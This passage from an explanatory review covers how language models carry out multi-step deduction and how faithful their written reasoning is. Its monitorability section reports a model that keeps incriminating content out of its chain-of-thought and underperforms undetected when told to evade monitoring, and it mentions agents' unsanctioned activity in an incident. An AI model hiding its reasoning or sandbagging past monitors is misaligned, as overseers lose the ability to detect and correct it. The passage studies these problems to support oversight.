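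The ProofWriter result is clearer. Removing every fact lowered the single-output model's score by only about four points, so its verdicts hardly depended on the facts. Without the facts, Selection-inference answered "Unknown" 69.7% of the time, gave the expected verdict 29.5% of the time, and gave a wrong verdict less than 1% of the time.

That result is strange because no valid proof was possible. When selection-inference gave a verdict, it was right about 97% of the time, far more often than guessing would be. The rules probably revealed the verdict, much like the clue that Kazemi and colleagues found in ProofWriter's rules. For "Anna is green", the test would keep the rule that nice people are green, and for "Ben is green", the rule that loud people are not green, so a system would get both verdicts right by repeating each rule's conclusion.

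Creswell and Shanahan suggest that the single-output model used this shortcut. Selection-inference probably did too, since its inference module tends to draw a rule's conclusion even when the selected facts don't satisfy the rule. In these cases, its answers could still have come from the written steps, but those steps can't have been valid.

Neither test shows by itself that an answer depends on the written steps. A model could reach an answer from the theory without writing down how, then add an irrelevant proof, and its accuracy would still fall when the theory changed. Selection-inference prevents this by design, because the halter receives the latest inference but never the theory.

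### Where the invented facts came from

Creswell and Shanahan also counted the EntailmentBank questions on which each system cited a fact not in the theory. Only Task 2 includes irrelevant facts.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proof and answer in one output | 10% | 60% |
| EntailmentWriter with answer | 3% | 0% |
| Proof in one output, halter | 15% | 23% |
| Proof in one output, halter, search | 18% | 40% |
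| Selection-inference, halter | 1% | 0% |
| Selection-inference, halter, search | 1% | 0% |

The 1% probably consists of badly formatted selections, which a program could filter out. The 60% applies only to Task 2. On ProofWriter, no system invented facts on more than 4% of questions. After training on ProofWriter's regular sentences, even the models that could invent facts rarely did.

EntailmentWriter wrote everything in one output, yet it invented almost nothing, because it also referred to statements by label. So labels keep a trace connected, even without separate modules. But they don't make the inferences valid. On ProofWriter, EntailmentWriter often ended with a statement that helped to answer the question but didn't follow from the statements it had selected. Withholding the question from the inference module is meant to prevent this.

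### The selection module still sees the question

The selection module needs the question to select relevant statements, so it can also be biased toward an answer from the start and select premises that lead to it. This bias does limited harm in a ProofWriter theory. The theory is consistent, so valid steps can't prove both a statement and its negation, however those steps were selected.

A biased selection matters more when the evidence supports conflicting answers. In the puzzle about the color of Greg the lion, the theory might include both a white lion and a green one. Creswell and colleagues point out that the trace would show which lion the system used, so a reader could decide whether to trust the result. But the trace doesn't show why the system chose that lion, and someone who reads only the trace might not realize there was another.

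The trace also doesn't show how the selection module weighed the statements. Splitting selection into smaller calls would reveal more of the process, but each call would still contain an unexplained choice. This weakness is especially important because these systems make most of their mistakes during selection.

### Answering sub-questions in separate calls

Creswell and colleagues argued from the design of their system that its traces were causal. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of answering sub-questions in separate calls, using ordinary questions. For example, to determine whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model writes two sub-questions about when each band formed. It answers each in a new call that contains neither the original question nor the other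 sub-question. In a final call, the model receives the original question with the answers, 1996 and 2004, and answers the original question.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this method with chain-of-thought and with a version in which the model writes the sub-questions and their answers in one output. They used one model, built on the same base as Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and 300 questions from each of four test sets.

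| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Sub-questions in one output | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a corrupted step | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

In the corruption test, the model inserted a mistake into one step and rewrote the steps after it. If the answer stayed the same, it may not have depended on that step. By this measure, answers depended on the written steps much more often with sub-questions than with chain-of-thought.

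In the other test, the user's message suggested that a particular wrong answer was correct. Radhakrishnan and colleagues never found a mention of this suggestion in the written reasoning, so the loss in accuracy reflects an influence that the reasoning doesn't show. Using separate calls reduced the loss by more than half. When the model wrote sub-questions in a single output, the loss was larger than with chain-of-thought, so the separation seems to have helped here rather than the question-and-answer format. The suggestion could still influence the calls that write the sub-questions and give the final verdict.

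Separate calls lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain-of-thought. The model scored 79.7% without any written reasoning, so separate calls kept only about a third of chain-of-thought's improvement. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question. At other times, the answers to the sub-questions supported more than one option, and the final call chose one without explanation.

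The corruption test is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. A system that corrects a mistake will keep its answer, and so appear less faithful than one that follows the mistake. Some steps have no bearing on the answer, so changing them should make no difference. Separate calls also did better on the suggestion test, which doesn't have these problems.

### Do reasoning models write what they rely on?

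Models trained to reason at length before answering, often called reasoning models, usually write one long chain-of-thought. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can be unfaithful:

- The model has already determined the answer, and the text justifies it afterwards. Researchers test for this by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
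- The model needs to write the text to reach the answer, but the words don't reflect the computation. Researchers test for this by changing or removing steps.
- The exact wording carries hidden information. Researchers test for this by rewording the text without changing its apparent meaning and seeing whether accuracy falls.

No one test detects all three, and Davies and Bearman found that no leading AI developer reports a full set.

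Hints often change a model's answer without being mentioned in its written reasoning. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where they changed a model's answer. The study covered 12 reasoning models, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests with the same kinds of hint had found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

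These percentages depend on what researchers count as an acknowledgment. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The percentages also depend on the kind of hint. Young cites Cornish and Rogers, who found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but under 2% of helpful ones on 445 logic puzzles.

The difficulty of the question also makes a large difference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity while it was still writing. They compared these predictions with those of another language model that could read only the text so far. On general-knowledge questions, the classifiers could often identify DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, both kinds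 of prediction improved at nearly the same rate, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer as it wrote. OpenAI's GPT-OSS showed a similar but smaller difference between the two sets of questions.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern by inserting errors. They took correct chains of thought from a 9-billion-parameter model, changed one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school-level word problems, 22.3% on knowledge questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. They mostly changed numbers in the word problems and text in the other tasks, but changing text in the word problems raised the figure only to 6.5%.

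A model that avoids the error in a changed step may have ignored the step or corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, but the results varied enormously with its instructions. The share of wrong answers didn't depend on those instructions. A smaller model trained to reason at length was less likely to follow the errors, so the pattern may be weaker in reasoning models.

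A faithful chain-of-thought can still be hard to interpret, because reading the steps doesn't reveal which ones mattered. For *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each step of the models' solutions to math problems, and measured how often they reached the same final answer. In one solution, two sentences suggested there might be an earlier mistake. One had no effect, while the other increased the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly.

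Despite these problems, what models write about their reasoning is informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. They measured the gain as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

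If an explanation raises the observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, average gains ranged from 11% to 37%. The conclusion was the same when observers read chains-of-thought instead of explanations written for users.

For 5% to 15% of the pairs, however, the explanation led every observer to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved. Mayne and colleagues judge explanations by how well they help observers predict answers, so an explanation that is useful in this sense may still omit part of what produced the answer.

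The newest models may be getting harder to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that several leading models wrote readable reasoning that generally contained what a person would need to reach the same output. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain-of-thought and better at controlling what it writes there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform undetected.

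OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Part of the problem is therefore that a model can behave better and also be harder to check. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although Argon's reasoning remained readable.

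### Checking a step and running the rest again

People who supervise AI systems need reasoning traces they can act on. OpenAI has said that chain-of-thought monitoring, had it been running, would probably have detected its agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face incident. But such monitoring works only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text.

Modular steps are easier to check because each inference comes with the exact statements the module received. A supervisor or another program can decide whether a conclusion such as "Anna is nice" follows from those statements without knowing the original question or reading the rest of the trace. A longer trace requires more checks, but each check remains small.

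The supervisor can also repair a step. Suppose the inference module receives "Tall people are loud" and "Ben is tall" but outputs "Anna is loud". A later round could combine this with "Loud people are not green" and wrongly conclude that Anna is not green. Creswell and colleagues suggest that a person could replace the false statement with "Ben is loud" and rerun the later steps. The program can keep all the earlier steps, and no later selection can use the statement about Anna. The researchers did not test this with people.

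A supervisor can also edit a chain-of-thought and have the model continue from there, but the edit may have no effect if the model can reach its answer without the edited step. Jia and Mu's results suggest that this is common on easy questions, although they tested inserted errors rather than corrections. In selection-inference, a correction always changes what is available to later modules, but the selection module may still not select it.

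Checking individual steps can't reveal what the system overlooked. To find missing evidence, such as the other lion, the supervisor has to read the theory as well as the trace. The same is true when LAMBADA returns "unknown", because there is no proof to check and the supervisor has to look through the rejected rules for one that the system should have used.

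## How reliable are current models on long chains of deduction?

Reasoning models released in 2026 rarely fail on a four-step proof, but most do little better than guessing once a proof is much more than ten steps deep. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight models on ProLong, a set of 2,400 yes-or-no questions about 1,200 Prolog programs. A Prolog interpreter answers the hardest of these questions in about half a second.

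### What a ProLong question asks

One of the programs, translated into office terms, has four rules. An employee may access a system if they are approved for it and have completed security training. They are approved if the system is authorized and they are verified. They are verified if they have passed a background check, and they pass the check if their identity is confirmed. The facts include that the HR portal is authorized, that Alice has completed security training, and that her identity is confirmed. The question is whether Alice may access the HR portal. Working back from that goal through the four rules leads to these three facts, so the answer is yes, and the depth is four.

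ProLong uses Prolog notation and meaningless symbols, so a model can't rely on outside knowledge. Exactly one rule or fact can establish each goal, and no rule leads back to itself, so the model never has to choose between options or backtrack. Making such choices was the weak point of selection-inference and LAMBADA. The model only has to look up the right rule, put the right names into it and keep track of what is left to prove.

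Each program comes with two questions, one provable and one for which a single necessary fact has been altered, so guessing would get half of them right.

### How accuracy falls with depth

All eight models answered shallow questions almost perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well up to depth 12, but its accuracy dropped sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was close to guessing at depth 22. The other models declined earlier. Two small Qwen3.5 models from Alibaba often reached their output limit before answering, even at depth 10.

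Depth understates how much harder the questions become. Most rules have more than one condition, so the number of goals grows much faster than the depth. These are the medians:

| Depth | Rules | Goals in a full proof | Length of the program in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 95 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 666 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 1,820 | 4,255 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 2,425 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

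If errors were independent, a model could complete half of the depth-10 proofs while making one error in about 330 goals. To complete half at depth 22, it could make only one error in about 8,000. GPT-5.5's high accuracy at depth 16 would imply a very low error rate if it checked every goal.

At the greatest depths, the models can't have written down every goal. Although they were allowed 64,000 tokens, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two others averaged fewer than 20,000 at every depth. For a depth-22 proof, that is under four tokens per goal, which is too few even to name each one.

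### "Unprovable" as the default answer

As the programs grew, several models increasingly answered "unprovable", whether or not a proof existed. The shift was strong in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 beyond depth 10, and milder in GPT-5.5. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" for 97 of the 100 provable goals and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones. Its accuracy was therefore at most 47%, slightly below the 50% it would have scored by always answering "unprovable".

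A correct "unprovable" verdict should be based on the one missing fact. GPT-5.5 gave 84 correct "unprovable" verdicts at depth 22. Al-Negheimish and colleagues used a language model to look for the stated reason in each, and checked a tenth of its judgments by hand. Only 34 of the 84 verdicts cited the missing fact. Another 21 cited a different statement that was actually provable, 15 gave a vague or incomplete proof, and 14 gave no reasoning.

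The researchers conclude that the reasoning doesn't reflect the actual derivation. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is weaker than the total suggests, because OpenAI releases only a summary of the model's reasoning. The 29 vague or empty answers may have had a sound basis that the summary left out, though the 21 wrong reasons are harder to explain this way. DeepSeek's full traces are public, and only 11% of its correct "unprovable" verdicts named the missing fact.

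When GPT-5.5 wrongly rejected a provable goal, it typically began the chain correctly and then said that a fact or rule was missing when it was in the program. By contrast, the most common error in the 2022 chain-of-thought proofs was inventing facts.

### Long proofs or long texts?

In the original test, deeper questions always came with longer programs, so either program length or question depth could have caused the decline. Al-Negheimish and colleagues separated the two by writing 50 programs of depth 10 and asking questions of six depths about each. In the office example, they would ask both whether Alice may access the portal and whether she is verified. They ran this version on four models with public weights (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models), and the table gives the averages.

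| Depth | Original test | Program length | Same program for all depths | Program length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% | 2,604 |
| 2 | 99.1% | 197 | 83.3% | 2,604 |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% | 2,604 |
| 6 | 89.5% | 690 | 76.5% | 2,604 |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% | 2,604 |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% | 2,604 |

Greater depth and longer programs reduced accuracy by similar amounts. With the length fixed, accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10. With the depth fixed at 2, a longer program lowered accuracy by 16 points. At depth 0, the model only has to find one fact, yet these models got about one in seven such questions wrong when the program was long.

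Deeper questions in this experiment also have more goals to establish, so the result doesn't show whether a long, unbranched chain would be as hard as a branching proof with the same number of goals.

A long theory would hinder some modules in a modular system less than it would hinder a model that reads everything at once. The inference module in selection-inference and the goal decomposition module in LAMBADA each receive only a few statements, however long the theory is. But the modules that select facts and rules have to read the whole list.

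### What the test leaves out, and what a checker adds

ProLong measures reasoning in text, without tools. A model that could run code would only have to pass the program to an interpreter, without translating it. The output cap also matters more than the unused tokens suggest. At depth 22, even 64,000 tokens would allow only about 11 per goal, so a complete written proof might not have fitted. The test is otherwise easy, because it has no negation, no recursion and no competing rules. The newest of the eight models is from April 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones, which may stay accurate at greater depths.

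Far longer AI-written proofs have turned out to be correct. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge found it with the company's model, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The model, the effort and the human guidance all differed from ProLong's, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of checking. But the Riemann result shows that a proof can be much more reliable than the model that wrote it, because Lean rejects any step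 that doesn't follow and the model can try again. A proof checker would not have caught ProLong's most common error, which was wrongly answering "unprovable", because that answer comes with no proof to check. Only a program that searches for a proof, such as the Prolog interpreter, can correct it.

### Finding one proof and finding them all

ProLong allows one proof per question. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses 900 problems with 2 to 19 proofs each and an average depth of six. In one example, Emma can enter a vault with a PIN, her fingerprint or a security escort, and each route follows from different premises.

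They define a proof by the premises it uses. A set of premises S counts if it entails the goal G and no smaller part of it does:

S ⊢ G, and S′ ⊬ G for every S′ ⊊ S

The symbol ⊢ means "entails", ⊬ means "does not entail", and S′ ⊊ S means that S′ is S with at least one premise removed. The models were prompted to find as many independent proofs as they could. A language model then translated the proof steps into logic, and a theorem prover checked them. This procedure agreed with human experts on 95% of proofs.

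| Model | Problems with at least one valid proof | Share of its proofs that were valid | Share of all proofs it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 90.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 91.2% | 76.9% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 88.0% | 77.0% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 61.7% | 47.8% | 15.7% |
| o3 | 58.3% | 50.8% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 9.7% | 6.0% |

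Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always found at least one proof, but it missed two in five of the proofs that existed. It found a proof slightly more often when more were available, succeeding on 97.3% of problems with eight or more proofs. However, the share of existing proofs it found fell from 70.0% on problems with two to four proofs to 48.5% on those with eight or more. This coverage also fell with depth, often earlier and faster than the share of valid proofs.

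Some of the low scores may reflect careless writing as well as poor logic. A step fails if it doesn't cite every premise it needs, even when the missing premise is in the problem. Wu and colleagues found few cases of misread premises and many invalid or insufficiently supported steps. When a model couldn't connect the premises to the conclusion, it often made up an intermediate statement to link them. The models date from 2025, so current ones may be better at both writing out steps and logic.

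One proof is enough to answer most questions, but some questions require all of them. For example, someone who wanted to keep Emma out of the vault would need every proof that she can get in, so that they could close every route. Prolog finds the remaining proofs by backtracking after each success, as it does after each failure. The models had no such procedure to follow and tended to settle on a few routes.

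### Do models chain backwards without being told to?

Current models sometimes chain backward without being told to. Al-Negheimish and colleagues published a complete trace from Qwen3-30B-Thinking, an Alibaba model, on a program with the same structure as the one about Alice. The prompt called for step-by-step thinking but didn't specify a direction. The model started from the goal, found the matching rule, and worked through that rule's two conditions down to the facts. Then it went back up, listing what each fact established. This is ordinary backward chaining, although the Prolog notation may have encouraged it, because textbooks explain Prolog programs this way.

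In *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), the most common link between reasoning steps was "infer", which runs forwards from a premise to a result. Language models labelled the links between nearly 248,000 steps in 1,260 traces, which came from five models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and debating topics. In an earlier version (2025), which covered traces from a single reasoning model, links from premise to conclusion made up 41.0% of the total. The remaining 59% does not measure backward reasoning, because most of those links concerned plans, checks and restatements.

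Lee and colleagues match backward chaining with a different label, "decompose", which links a plan to a more detailed plan. The match is loose, since one of their examples goes from "Let's compute this equation step by step" to the first multiplication, which divides up the work without identifying what would establish a goal. The label also covers a plan repeated as a heading. The frequency of "decompose" would therefore be a poor estimate of how often models chain backwards.

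The models' reasoning traces contain a good deal of searching. Lee and colleagues counted 2,514 places where a model assumed one possibility and then moved on to another, and 161 proofs by contradiction. Models also checked recent steps about 19 times per trace, and when they corrected a step, the share of valid steps rose from 64% to 84%.

This changes how errors affect the result. In the earlier calculation for selection-inference, one wrong selection ruined the proof. In the reasoning models' traces on mathematics and science, 79.6% of the faulty steps did not feed into the final answer, usually because the model had abandoned that line of reasoning or corrected it. Another 6.0% fed into an answer that was right anyway, and only 14.4% led to a wrong one. These figures depend on a language model's judgment of which steps were faulty. When the researchers checked a sample of the steps it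 had flagged, 61% were clearly errors and another 19% were partly errors.

### Training a model to reason backwards

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) claim in *Constructing Reverse Thinking* that reasoning models work forwards by default, and they tried to change this through training. They had DeepSeek-R1 write backward solutions to mathematics problems, then trained smaller models on a mixture of these and forward solutions. Next they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Part of the reward depended on whether the model opened its answer with the tag "think" or "backward". A separate classifier judged which direction suited the problem.

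After this training, the 14-billion-parameter model reasoned backwards on 12% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, 30% of the harder ones in MATH-500 and 22% of the competition problems in AIME. It did so on 79% of 300 problems constructed to suit backward reasoning. Because the model had been rewarded for choosing a direction, these figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary model reasons backwards.

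"Backward" also has a broad meaning in this study. It includes proof by contradiction, finding the error in a given solution, and problems with the known and unknown quantities swapped.

Accuracy improved only slightly. Across GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME, Liu and colleagues identified 171 problems that they thought were easier to solve backwards. Judging by the percentages, the trained 14-billion-parameter model answered five more of these correctly than it had before training. Its responses to the four test sets became 31% shorter on average, but the training also rewarded short correct answers. There was no second model given the same training on forward solutions only, so we cannot tell how much of either change came from the direction of reasoning.

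### A small network that learned to chain backwards

A model can compute its steps in the opposite direction to the one in which it writes them. Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) found this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*. They studied a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, with six layers and only 1.2 million parameters. Its input is a tree of 16 numbered nodes, given as a shuffled list of links from parent to child, with the root and one goal node marked. The model writes the path from the root to the goal but computes it backwards from the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it was right on 99.7% of new ones.

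*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) gives an example of a tree in which the path from the root to the goal is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. Node 4 also leads to 13, and node 8 also leads to 11. Someone who starts at the root can't tell whether to go to 8 or 13, but someone who starts at the goal can trace the path back without making any choices, because every node has only one parent.

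The network uses this. Each layer contains an attention head, a component that copies information from one position in the text to another.

1. The first layer attaches each parent to its child, so that the entry for 9 also records that its parent is 5. It also copies the goal, 9, to the position where the network will write its next output.
2. The second layer looks for the entry of 9, finds the parent, 5, and copies it to that same position.
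3. The third layer does the same for 5 and finds 2, the fourth finds 8, and the fifth reaches the root, 4.

The network now has the whole path from the goal to the root, so it writes 8 as the first move. It goes through the layers again for each later move.

To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced one head's output with its output for a different tree, chosen so that the head should have reached the same node in both. If the head only finds that node, the swap should not hurt performance. For paths of up to five links, the network kept nearly all of its performance.

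The network can climb at most five links from a node because each layer after the first climbs one. On longer paths, it also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, stores these partial paths at unused positions in the text and joins them. If that fails, it uses a rule of thumb that checks whether the next nodes are dead ends.

### Writing steps in place of layers

A network that writes its intermediate steps is not limited by its number of layers. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved that a one-layer transformer can learn the same task if it is allowed to write the path from the goal up to the root first and then reverse it. It needs two attention heads, one to find the next node and one to track whether the network is moving up to the root or back down to the goal.

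Maltoni and Ferrara distinguish vertical reasoning, which happens across a network's layers, from horizontal reasoning, which happens along the text it writes. Horizontal reasoning was easier to learn and needed fewer layers. They also trained a two-layer network to decide whether a statement follows from a list of five implications. For example, A implies E if the list includes A implies B, B implies C, C implies D and D implies E. The worked solutions in the training data started from A, and the network learned to write its chain in the same order. Without worked solutions, the networks failed to learn either task properly, except where they could exploit a quirk in the data.

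A transformer can learn to reason in either direction, depending on the task and the examples. In the tree task, climbing from the goal requires no choices, so it is unsurprising that training produced this strategy. Maltoni and Ferrara point out that what a small network can do on one task doesn't show that large language models work the same way.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, examined the internal workings of larger models, with at least 4 billion parameters, that had been trained on ordinary text. The prompts contained worked proofs in a compact notation that ran forwards from the facts. The models' predictions were least certain at three points in each step: which fact to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply. Their predictions were much more certain when they wrote the resulting conclusion.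 Creswell and colleagues gave the same three choices to their selection module.

About 3% of the attention heads largely controlled each of these decisions. The researchers changed a fact or rule in the prompt so that a different choice became correct. Restoring the original activity of only those heads then largely restored the original choice. Disabling the heads sharply reduced accuracy on ProofWriter and PrOntoQA, while disabling the same number of random heads had little effect. The models still wrote traces in the correct format, so a correctly formatted trace does not show that the reasoning behind it is intact.

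Nguyen and colleagues also looked for attention heads that followed the order of search in the examples, such as finishing one branch before starting the next. They found some, but the effect was weaker and varied between models. The models appear to have clearer mechanisms for making a single choice than for following an overall strategy.

### Would an imposed procedure help newer models?

The earlier comparisons of selection-inference, LAMBADA and SymBa used models released in 2024 or before, so they don't show whether such procedures still help. HBLR's lead over chain-of-thought shrank from 14 points with GPT-4 to 6 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In their traces, reasoning models now do some of what a chaining program does, such as returning to an earlier choice, without any program.

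The number of calls would be a serious problem on proofs as large as ProLong's. *LogicTree* attributes LAMBADA's lower proof accuracy partly to its greater number of steps, each of which is another chance of error. In the proof that Anna is green, LAMBADA made seven calls for each goal that needed a rule and two for each goal that was a fact. At that rate, a depth-22 program would take about 23,000 calls, and in many of them the model would have to read thousands of facts or rules. To complete half of these proofs, the model could make only one harmful error in about 34,000 calls on average.

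Selection-inference would derive about 2,400 statements to reach the goal. Each statement takes one call to select and one to infer, so it would need at least 4,800 calls, even if it made no useless inferences. Larger steps would reduce both numbers, and Kazemi and colleagues expected stronger models to be able to take them. But larger steps would also make each call less narrow and therefore harder to check.
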